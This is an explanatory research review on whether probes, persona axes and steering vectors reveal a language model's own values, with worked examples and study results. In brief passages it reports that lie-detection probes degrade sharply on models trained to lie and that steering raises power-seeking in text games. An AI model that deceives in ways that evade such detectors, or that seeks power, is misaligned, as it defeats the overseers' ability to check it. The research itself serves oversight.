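Closeness to the default persona is at best indirect evidence of a model's values. If tests have shown that the model normally puts honesty first, a state near the default makes it somewhat more likely that the model will do so in its next reply. The low rate of harmful replies near the assistant end of the axis supports this reasoning. But the evidence about honesty comes from the tests, and the axis only helps apply it to a new situation.

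Distance from the default persona is even weaker evidence of values. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. A single score for similarity to the assistant therefore can't separate two characters with opposite values. The traits at the two ends of the axis also mostly describe manner, with "grounded" and "flexible" at one end and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" at the other.

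Fiction also makes the axis harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only to measure movement, not as the one true assistant direction. It reports that features connected with storytelling push the model's state along the axis in the same direction as features active in role play. A model that writes a ghost story at a user's request may therefore appear to leave its default persona while its priorities remain the same.

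Long sessions raise the same problem. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on transcripts of coding sessions far longer than the coding chats in which Lu and colleagues saw little drift. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Adding an exchange of about 78 tokens moved all 23 back towards their usual assistant manner. The drift mainly affected the models' self-descriptions and writing style, so it is weak evidence that their priorities had changed.

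To test whether position on the axis is related to a particular value, researchers would need to observe the model at several distances from the default persona, in situations where that value conflicts with another. If the model put honesty before the user's comfort both as an assistant and as an angel, its priority would have stayed the same despite a large move along the axis. If it stopped putting honesty first after an emotional conversation while its position stayed in the assistant range, researchers couldn't have detected the change from its position alone.

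## When does a probe for a value measure the model's own value?

A probe measures a model's own value only if its score still tracks the model's priorities when the words, topic, speaker, instructions and expected answer change. Value probes usually learn from labels that describe texts, such as "this passage favours honesty", and a model can represent what a passage favours without sharing that preference.

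### How researchers train and test a probe

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples:

1. Researchers collect texts and label each one 1 if it expresses the value and 0 if it doesn't.
2. They run the texts through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and record one hidden state per text at a chosen layer.
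3. They adjust w and b to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is −log P(h) for a text labelled 1 and −log(1 − P(h)) for a text labelled 0.
4. They measure how well the probe classifies texts that they left out of the third step.

If the probe gives a text a 0.9 probability of being labelled 1, the loss is 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A value direction is w scaled to length 1.

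Accuracy on new texts means little without a baseline. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that a probe on Gemma 2 9B separated obedient from emancipative answers with 96.7 percent accuracy. But 90 percent of the 60 items belonged to one class, so the probe got only four more items right than a rule that always picks that class. A probe for sacred and secular values was less accurate, at 93.3 percent, but got 18 more items right than always picking the larger class.

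A probe for one value may also respond to values in general. To check for this, *BACH-V* (2026) trained each probe on 720 sentences and then applied it to the sentences for every other value. A valid probe should score its own value's sentences clearly higher than the others.

### What a high score may reflect

Suppose a probe for honesty passes these checks. Its score could still have any of six sources:

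| Source of the score | Honesty example |
|---|---|
| Words in the text | The training texts for honesty often contain "truth", so a sentence calling truth overrated scores high. |
| Topic | Many of those texts describe court testimony, so any courtroom scene scores high. |
| Another speaker's value | The user writes "I never lie to my friends", and the score rises before the model replies. |
| An instruction in the prompt | The system prompt contains "Be honest", and the score falls when someone deletes it. |
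| The expected answer | The user points out an obvious error and asks "Was that wrong?", so "yes" is likely whatever the model's priorities. |
| The model's own priority | A user shares a weak poem, nothing in the prompt mentions honesty, and the score is high when the model is about to put honesty before the user's feelings. |

In a conversation, it is hard to separate the model's value from another speaker's. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on human-annotated texts about Schwartz's ten values, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. They then staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a model playing the user. After each turn, they ran the conversation back through the assistant, applied the probe to the last token of the reply, and subtracted the score for one value from the score for its rival.

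When only the user promoted a value, the assistant's scores tended to move towards that value. In the conversations about universalism and power, the shift reversed which value scored higher. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the assistant shifts towards the value the user promotes. They may be right, but the last token's state also carries information from the user's messages, which now contained more talk of power. One could test this by keeping the assistant's reply fixed and swapping the user's messages. If the score changed just as much, the probe would be tracking the user's value.

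A probe can also pick up the model's instructions instead of the property it is meant to measure. Von Klinski and colleagues first tested probes on true answers that followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers that followed a persona prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to distinguish them. One probe uses the model's state as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". In Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.901 in the first test and 0.328 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

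Another of their tests made false answers more likely by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded them. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.399 there, but the "Did you lie?" probe scored a perfect 1. Evidently, a probe can pass a test for one confound and still fail a test for another.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising the answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

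selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe for parts of speech on the first layer of the language model ELMo was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same real accuracy, 97.3 percent, but reached 92.8 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4).

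*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because it requires a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. Belinkov's review of the field, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. This matters for values, which are usually properties of a whole reply.

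*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

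Researchers could test an honesty probe by shuffling the honest and dishonest labels within each scenario and retraining it. A probe that did no better when trained on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would only be recognising scenarios.

### Decodable does not mean used

Selectivity concerns what the hidden states contain, but the model may not use all of it, which Belinkov regards as a main limitation of probing. The model is trained first on its own task and the probe later on another, so nothing in the procedure connects the probe's accuracy to the model's output. He describes work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could predict a property from the model's hidden states even though the property was the same in every training example and so could not help the model with its task. He also cites a study in which models tended to rely on properties that were easy to extract,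 so decodability is at least weak evidence of use.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information from BERT's hidden states. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it had found. For a direction v of length 1, this means

h′ = h − (h · v) v

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how this affected BERT's accuracy (in percent) at predicting words from its last layer.

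| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe for phrase starts was 85 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent from guessing, yet removing the information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much a property mattered for word prediction, although six is a small number for a correlation.

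The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one, so a null result at one layer does not prove that the model never uses the property.

### How well probes generalise in current models

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical sentences usually still worked on types of error absent from their training data. They were more accurate on types of error included in that data, by an average of 6.6 or 14.0 percent, depending on where in the sentence the researchers took the hidden state.

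Probes for other properties transfer less well. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to estimate how likely a model was to answer correctly. These probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same field, but not consistently when the field changed, for example from factual questions to mathematics. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency did 37.9 percent worse on new collections of texts, and concluded that the probes had relied partly on language and topic.

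The most relevant result for values comes from *Did You Lie?*, which tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to lie, and every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. Trained lying is closer to a disposition of the model itself than prompted lying, where the instruction to lie is in the input. A value probe validated only on prompted values could likewise do much worse on values the model learned in training.

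A probe's predictions for one persona can also be biased towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found this bias when it trained probes on one persona's preferences and applied them to other personas. The predictions showed no particular bias towards the default assistant's preferences. One would expect such a bias if those preferences underlay every persona and the probes had detected them.

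### What matched examples remove

Better training texts can remove some confounds. Jin and colleagues fitted their value vectors to matched texts, in which characters act on opposite values in the same scene. In the matched texts about security, "financial" and "family" appeared under both labels, so these topics no longer predicted the label.

The words that remained one-sided were mostly about the value itself, with "safe", "secure" and "peace" in the texts favouring security and "freely" and "unpredictability" in the texts against it. This is hard to avoid, since a text in favour of security will mention safety, but it means the probe could still be detecting safety words. Jin and colleagues translated their vectors into tokens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the top tokens for security included "security", "diligence" and "Installing". They take such lists as evidence that the vectors have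 the intended meaning, but a detector of security-related words would produce a similar list. Sentences such as "I'm tired of being safe", which mention safety without favouring it, could help show whether a probe detects the value or only the words.

The study of six moral foundations, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, shows how much a probe's direction depends on the comparison texts. It also fitted probes for six non-moral properties, including tense and sentiment. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.013 when each property had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared one pool of 40 neutral statements. The similarity was higher with the shared pool because every direction contained the same general contrast with neutral text.

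The moral foundations averaged about 0.26 when the sentences were matched. They therefore share something beyond that general contrast, but the study did not control for emotional charge, so they could share that rather than morality.

Matching also can't change what the labels describe. In both studies, the labels record the value or moral content of a text, not which values the model itself prioritizes.

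### Stability under resampling

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* fitted each moral probe in OLMo-2 1B to 32 pairs of sentences. With 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, a probe could separate the sentences perfectly along many different directions. To test how much the direction depended on the choice of pairs, the study retrained each probe 200 times, each time on 32 pairs drawn at random from the original 32, allowing repeats. It counted a direction as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

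By this rule, all six directions were unstable in layers 0 to 2, and the results were mixed in layers 3 to 5. In layers 6 to 15, all were stable except the one for authority at layer 8, which scored 0.792. The averages ranged only from 0.740 to 0.852, so the differences are smaller than these labels suggest.

The threshold of 0.8 is also fairly low, because each resample contains about 64 percent of the original pairs. Suppose the 32 pairs had nothing in common, so that the difference within each pair was at right angles to all the others. If researchers averaged the differences, the original direction and a resampled one would still have a cosine of about 0.71. If the probe gave every distinct pair the same weight, however often it was drawn, the cosine would be √0.64 = 0.80. The real pairs must have something in common, since the probes were nearly always right on held-out pairs, but the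 stability scores add little to that evidence.

Even a perfect stability score would show only that researchers had estimated a direction reliably from one collection of sentences. Resampling changes which sentences are used to fit the direction, but it doesn't test the model in new situations where its priorities could change. A direction for the past tense could be just as stable, and the study's tense probe also reached 100 percent accuracy, but these results wouldn't show that the model is committed to the past tense.

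Fitting directions to new texts is a harder test than resampling. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, average similarity under resampling was 0.72 to 0.85. The study then fitted directions to 30 moral vignettes written by other researchers, and their similarity to the directions from its own sentences was only 0.07 to 0.21. Noise explains part of the gap, because each foundation had only five vignettes. All six similarities were positive, but directions that share a label can evidently differ a great deal.

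The probes' cut-offs were less reliable than their directions. On longer stories about moral dilemmas, each direction ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95 percent of pairs. But the cut-offs between "moral" and "neutral" had been fitted to single sentences and no longer worked on the stories. For authority and loyalty, the classifications were close to chance. A change in a conversation's style could therefore move a probe's score across the cut-off even if the model's priorities stayed the same.

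### From beliefs to values

Researchers who probe for beliefs have faced the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in LLaMA 30B. The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, but 37 to 41 percent accurate, worse than guessing, on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

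They argue that more data can't fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify or accepted by scientists. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and get the same score. To separate truth from all of them, researchers would need disputed statements, which they can't label reliably.

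Requiring consistent answers doesn't help much either. A probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one may be tracking truth, but a probe for "true and commonly believed" can also meet this condition.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even an accurate probe might not measure a belief. In their example, an uncle is always wrong about whether stock prices will rise. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares. They therefore say that something represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. They leave open whether models have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

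Newer probes do better than those from 2023. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied the four conditions from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. It found that probes were highly accurate in large models, and its steering experiments gave evidence that models use the representations the probes find. Those representations were moderately coherent, and their directions were uniform across subjects when the training data were diverse. This suggests that the 2023 failures were partly due to narrow training data, but a probe may still track a property that only coincides with the intended one.

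In most training texts, putting honesty first coincides with behaving as an assistant should, so a probe could track either. A coherence test wouldn't separate them, because a probe for socially approved answers might also rank honesty above comfort, comfort above speed, and honesty above speed. Even a probe that does track honesty may not measure the model's own value, because a model can encode which option is honest and then choose on other grounds.

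Training examples are harder to label for values than for beliefs. When von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on prompts that demanded wrong answers, the correct labels were still clear, because a city's location doesn't depend on the prompt. But suppose a model flatters the user because a prompt tells it to. The model might normally put honesty first but give more weight to obeying the prompt, or it might never have put honesty first. The reply alone doesn't show which label is correct.

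Value probes are in one respect easier to check than belief probes, because researchers can observe a model's choices but can't check a belief probe on a statement whose truth is unknown. They can apply a value probe just before the model replies and then see what it does. If the probe's training labels come from the model's choices, the probe isn't independent evidence of the value, but it can still show whether hidden states predict choices in unfamiliar situations.

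### Splits that a value probe should pass

A random division of the texts leaves the same topics, phrases and speakers in both the training and the test data. A value probe should instead pass tests that hold out whole groups:

| Held out | Training data | Test data | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Honesty in medicine and education | Honesty in sport and business | The probe relies on subject matter. |
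| Wordings | Texts that name honesty or truth | Texts that show honesty only through actions, or that praise "truth" and then deceive | The probe relies on vocabulary. |
| Speakers | The model's own honest and dishonest replies | The same replies after users who praise or mock honesty | The probe follows the user's value. |
| Roles | The default assistant | The model as a salesperson, a rival or a spy | The probe is tied to one persona. |
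| Value conflicts | Honesty against the user's comfort | Honesty against loyalty or privacy | The probe detects one familiar trade-off. |

When the model plays a role, a good probe's score should match the model's choices in that role. If the model really does put honesty last when it plays a spy, for example, the probe's honesty score should fall.

Within every split, some prompts should ask for honesty, some for tact, and some for neither, and the honest reply should sometimes be the less likely one. Holding out several groups at once also helps, because a probe that relies on both topic and vocabulary can still use one when only the other changes.

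Conflicts between values are the hardest case, because a hidden state can represent both values without showing which the model will prioritize. In one dilemma from the moral-foundations study, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The directions for such dilemmas drew about equally on the two foundations. The labels only separated dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they didn't indicate which foundation should come first.

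A probe for a model's priorities needs hidden states from before the reply begins, labeled with the model's own choices. It also needs a baseline that uses only the prompt, such as a classifier trained on a different model's text embeddings. If the baseline predicts the choices as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting only what kind of situation the prompt describes.

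## What do interventions on hidden states add?

An intervention can show that changing a hidden state changes a model's choice, which a similarity score or a probe can't. In recent experiments, adding a direction associated with a value to a model's hidden states made the model express that value more often and act on it in text-based games. But a successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction to make choices, and very different directions can have the same effect.

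### Steering, ablation and patching

Suppose a user shares a weak poem and the model is about to say so. The model's hidden state is (20, 2), and the value direction v is (0, 1), where positive components along v represent honesty and negative ones represent flattery.

Steering has four steps:

1. Researchers fit a direction v, usually by subtracting one group's average hidden state from another's.
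2. They choose a layer and a strength α.
3. While the model runs, they add the direction to the hidden state at that layer, often at every token: h′ = h + αv.
4. They compare the output with that of the unsteered model and, ideally, with the output after adding a random vector of the same length.

With α = −4, the state becomes (20, −2). If the model now praises the poem, moving its state along v was enough to change the choice. But the researchers chose the size of the move, and the model's own states may never differ that much along v.

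Directional ablation tests whether the model's behavior depends on the direction. As in *Amnesic Probing*, it subtracts the state's component along v, (h · v) v, which leaves (20, 0). If the model no longer puts honesty first, that behavior depended on something stored along v. But a projection of zero may be unusual. If honest replies have projections around 12 and flattering ones around 8, a state at 0 resembles neither. Setting every projection to the average, 10, removes the difference without creating such a state.

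Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activation in place of the new one.
3. Let the later layers finish. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

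To patch a single direction, researchers replace only the projection onto it:

h_B′ = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v) v

For the poem, researchers could take the projection from a run in which the model flattered the user. If that projection is −2, the state again becomes (20, −2), but the size of the change now comes from the model's own states. Of these methods, patching therefore comes closest to testing what the model normally uses.

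A failed intervention isn't conclusive either. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which researchers disabled one component and others took over, which hid the disabled component's normal role.

### Ten values with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han and colleagues asked whether a model expresses a value through the same mechanism with and without a prompt that asks for it. They collected 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's ten values. The models answered with an empty system prompt and with one that told them to prioritise a particular value. For each value, the researchers fitted one direction without the value prompt (the intrinsic vector) and one with it (the prompted vector).

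The two vectors for the same value had positive cosine similarity, so they partly overlapped. To test the rest, Han and colleagues removed from each vector its projection onto the other. For the intrinsic vector, this is

v_unique = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] v_prompt

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and gave it the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with different priorities and asks respondents how similar they are to each person, on a six-point scale. They also collected free-form answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the English scores changed, averaged over the ten values.

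| Vector added | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic, shared part removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Both full vectors had large effects on the questionnaire. Subtracting the shared part removed most of the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire and about half of the prompted vector's. In free-form answers, both vectors kept about half their effect. The part unique to the prompted vector may therefore do more to help the model fill in a questionnaire as instructed than to help it express a value. Some of the decline could also be due to steering with a shorter vector, since the subtraction removed 32 to 73 percent of the prompted vectors' length.

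The researchers chose the layer and strength using this questionnaire, which probably inflates the measured gains somewhat. However, the full vectors also increased value expression in written dilemmas and on a benchmark based on real user queries.

### Why positive cosine did not mean one mechanism

A positive cosine shows only that two vectors partly point in the same direction. If their cosine is c, the part of each vector perpendicular to the other is √(1 − c²) times the vector's full length. That is 80 percent of the length at a cosine of 0.6, and still 44 percent at 0.9. Experiments can test whether this perpendicular part matters, and here they showed that it did.

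Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for the same value. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, although each came from a different value. They interpret this common direction as compliance with instructions. Steering models along it also made them follow instructions about gender more closely in translation, a task unrelated to the ten values.

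The unique part of the intrinsic vectors instead made replies more varied. When the researchers steered with it, 40 percent of all two-word sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20 percent for the unique part of the prompted vectors.

The shared part seems to encode something about the values themselves, because its ten directions formed groups that roughly matched Schwartz's circle. The directions that separated intrinsic from prompted expression did not form such groups. Still, a model could learn this arrangement from how people write about values, without adopting any of them.

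### From questionnaires to actions

Han and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores a player's power-seeking and ethical violations. The table shows how steering changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores.

| Value added | Score | Intrinsic vector | Prompted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Power-seeking | +6.6% | +11.3% |
| Power | Violations | +9.0% | +12.3% |
| Benevolence | Power-seeking | −3.2% | −3.1% |
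| Benevolence | Violations | −9.8% | −7.5% |

Adding a random vector might also change these scores, but a general disturbance to the model would not easily explain why the power and benevolence directions had opposite effects. This result is better evidence than the questionnaire that the directions can influence choices.

Steering doesn't show which values Qwen holds, because it adds a value whether or not the model already favoured it. The researchers could fit an intrinsic vector for each of the ten values. Steering tended to have less effect on values for which models already scored high (correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones), so a large gain is not evidence that the model already held the value strongly.

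The vectors may also encode the topic of the question. In one example for achievement, the reply that expressed the value answered a question about getting a higher salary, and the reply that didn't express it answered one about how to stop tying self-worth to productivity. Averaging over thousands of queries removes accidental differences, but it can't remove a topic that regularly accompanies the value.

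The experiment also does not show whether these directions are necessary for the model to express the values. Han and colleagues removed the overlap from the vectors they added, not from the model's hidden states. To test this, they would have to ablate a direction during ordinary use and see whether the model still expressed the value.

### A choice between two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a hidden change can affect a later choice when the text contains no trace of the change. They fitted a vector for valence (how positive or negative a state is) to first-person passages about states such as serenity and dread, then removed the directions along which hidden states varied most in neutral passages.

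In each session, a model wrote six passages about each of two zones with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". The researchers steered the model while it wrote about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose which zone to continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. But it also made the passages about that zone more cheerful, so the model could have been responding to its own words.

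Another version ruled out this explanation by using the same text in every condition. The model wrote all the passages without steering, and the researchers then ran the finished text through it again, steering only during the turns about one zone. A transformer caches the results of processing earlier tokens, and attention reads this cache when the model processes later ones, so steering could still affect the choice.

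The researchers measured preference with a choice margin:

margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with positive steering. If we consider only these two answers, the probability of choosing the steered zone rose from 86 to 97 percent. Across sessions, the effect grew with the strength of steering and reversed when the steering's sign was reversed. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects.

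Five of the seven models showed a robust effect. In all five, the effect changed sign when the model was asked which zone to avoid, as it should if steering had made the zone seem better or worse.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo a tool that cleared any steering. OLMo used it on about 35 percent of turns under full negative steering, compared with about 7 percent under steering in random directions and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering.

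These are good reasons to think hidden states can guide choices, but weaker evidence that the model has a preference of its own. Steering passages about a visitor called Maya shifted the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. It also shifted the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the induced state mainly becomes a property of the zone. The model may then pick the better zone much as it would pick a restaurant with good reviews, which requires no lasting priority such as honesty or security.

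### The same direction before and after alignment training

Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment at four stages of OLMo's training: the base model, a version trained on example replies, a version further trained on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimisation), and the finished assistant. They also fitted a valence vector at each stage. Every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.995, which means they were less than six degrees apart.

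The effect on choice changed much more. Steering hardly affected the base model's choices, had a small effect after training on example replies, and had nearly as large an effect after preference optimisation as in the finished assistant. The results were nearly the same whether the researchers steered each version with its own vector or with the finished assistant's.

The base model could already represent valence, which helps predict how a story about dread continues. Later training changed how much that representation influenced the model's choices. Similar directions alone therefore don't show that alignment training left the role of valence unchanged, or that the base model already had the assistant's preferences. Similarly, an honesty direction could stay the same while the model learned to put honesty first, or stopped doing so.

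The base model also hardly responded to cheerful or gloomy text, so perhaps it was bad at answering the question. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because training on example replies already teaches a model to answer questions, and most of the increase came after that training.

A similarity of 0.995 is hard to interpret without a baseline, even as evidence about representation. All four versions processed the same passages, and each later version started from the weights of an earlier one. If the directions for "indoor" and "outdoor" were just as similar across stages, the figure would reflect that training changes directions little in general.

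### Random directions and strong steering

Steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to a direction's label. Gemma-3-27B, one of the two models without a robust valence effect, tended to avoid any zone where Berg and Kaiser had steered it, and it sometimes responded strongly to random directions. In some models, directions for ordinary concepts such as size or speed shifted the choice the same way whether they were added or subtracted. Researchers can detect such effects by both adding and subtracting each direction and by adding random vectors of the same length, a control that the small steering test with YAR's identity document lacked.

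Strong steering can also damage other abilities. Han and colleagues found that higher strengths lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they used the highest strength that reduced Qwen's score by less than five points. In Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 changed the prompted vectors' average gain on the Chinese questionnaire from +1.36 to −1.71, but the gain in free-form Chinese answers rose slightly, from +0.41 to +0.52. The stronger steering may therefore have disrupted the model's use of the answer scale without reversing the values it expressed.

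### Effects that differ between inputs

An average gain can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets. They steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the difference between its score for the answer with the target trait and its score for the other answer. Steerability is the slope of that difference as the strength increases. If half the questions have a slope of +3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is +1, even though steering shifts the model towards the wrong answer on half of them.

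In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The effect also depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or worded "Yes" or "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they fitted the vectors.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the hidden states in each training pair had high cosine similarity to the final vector, and when the two groups of states were well separated along that vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Cosine similarity has a better use here, since researchers can use it to check whether the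 differences point in a similar direction before relying on their average.

Both studies used Llama 2, an old model, but newer models also respond unevenly. Two of Berg and Kaiser's seven models showed no robust effect, and in Gemma 3 the effect of steering on some answers reversed after a conversation about chakras. Researchers who use steering as evidence of a stable value should therefore report the result for each situation as well as the average.

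### Different directions with the same effect

A direction that changes a model's output in the intended way is not necessarily the only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation for small changes:

change in output scores ≈ αJv

The matrix J describes how the output scores respond to a change in the hidden state. If adding a vector n to the hidden state doesn't change the scores, then Jn = 0 and J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n steer the model identically. For example, if later layers don't use the third coordinate, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 5) have the same effect despite a cosine similarity of 0.20. In a real model, few directions may have exactly zero effect, but many have very little.

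Venkatesh and Kurapath fitted two vectors for each of five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one from the difference between two averages and the other from the direction of greatest variation. The two vectors for a trait had cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This small difference is informative only if both vectors clearly changed the output, since two vectors that did almost nothing would also have similar effects.

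They also added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the steering vectors, which made little difference. How surprising this is depends on the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has length 10, the modified vector has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it, so we would expect the two to have similar effects.

In his thesis, Braun fitted vectors with seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall. A low cosine between two honesty directions therefore does not by itself show that they affect a model differently. In the study of intrinsic and prompted values, however, the difference between the vectors did matter, because the parts unique to each had their own effects.

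The direction that best identifies a value may not be the best one for changing it. Han and colleagues trained probes that classified value-expressing replies very accurately, but steering Qwen with the intrinsic probes' weights raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points, while steering with the difference between averages raised them by 2.41.

### When patching takes an unused route

Patching can also produce the right answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that returns its input. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. Since the second coordinate is always zero and the first has no effect, the output normally comes entirely from the third.

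Now suppose that researchers patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch worked by turning a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which is normally zero, but the result makes the direction seem to carry the input.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John hands something to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model choose the other name. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it flipped the answer.

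| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside one feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction inside that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it greatly weakened that answer. Most of the weakening depended on a component of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. The direction in the residual stream passed further tests, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to this problem.

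In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" because the network's weights do allow the patch to work. They also argue that the test would reject genuine directions. In the tiny network, they take the direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the input, and remove the part that can't affect the output. Patching along what remains has only 20 percent of the original effect.

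This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. If one scales it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, both the genuine and the illusory directions keep their full effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the genuine one does. Either way, the test can't identify the illusion in this network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch flipped so few answers. Makelov and colleagues defend it on the grounds that several components usually contribute to one decision, so a large shift from one component matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The contrast with the whole block also remains, and it is a good reason not to infer from the trained direction's effect that the model normally uses that direction.

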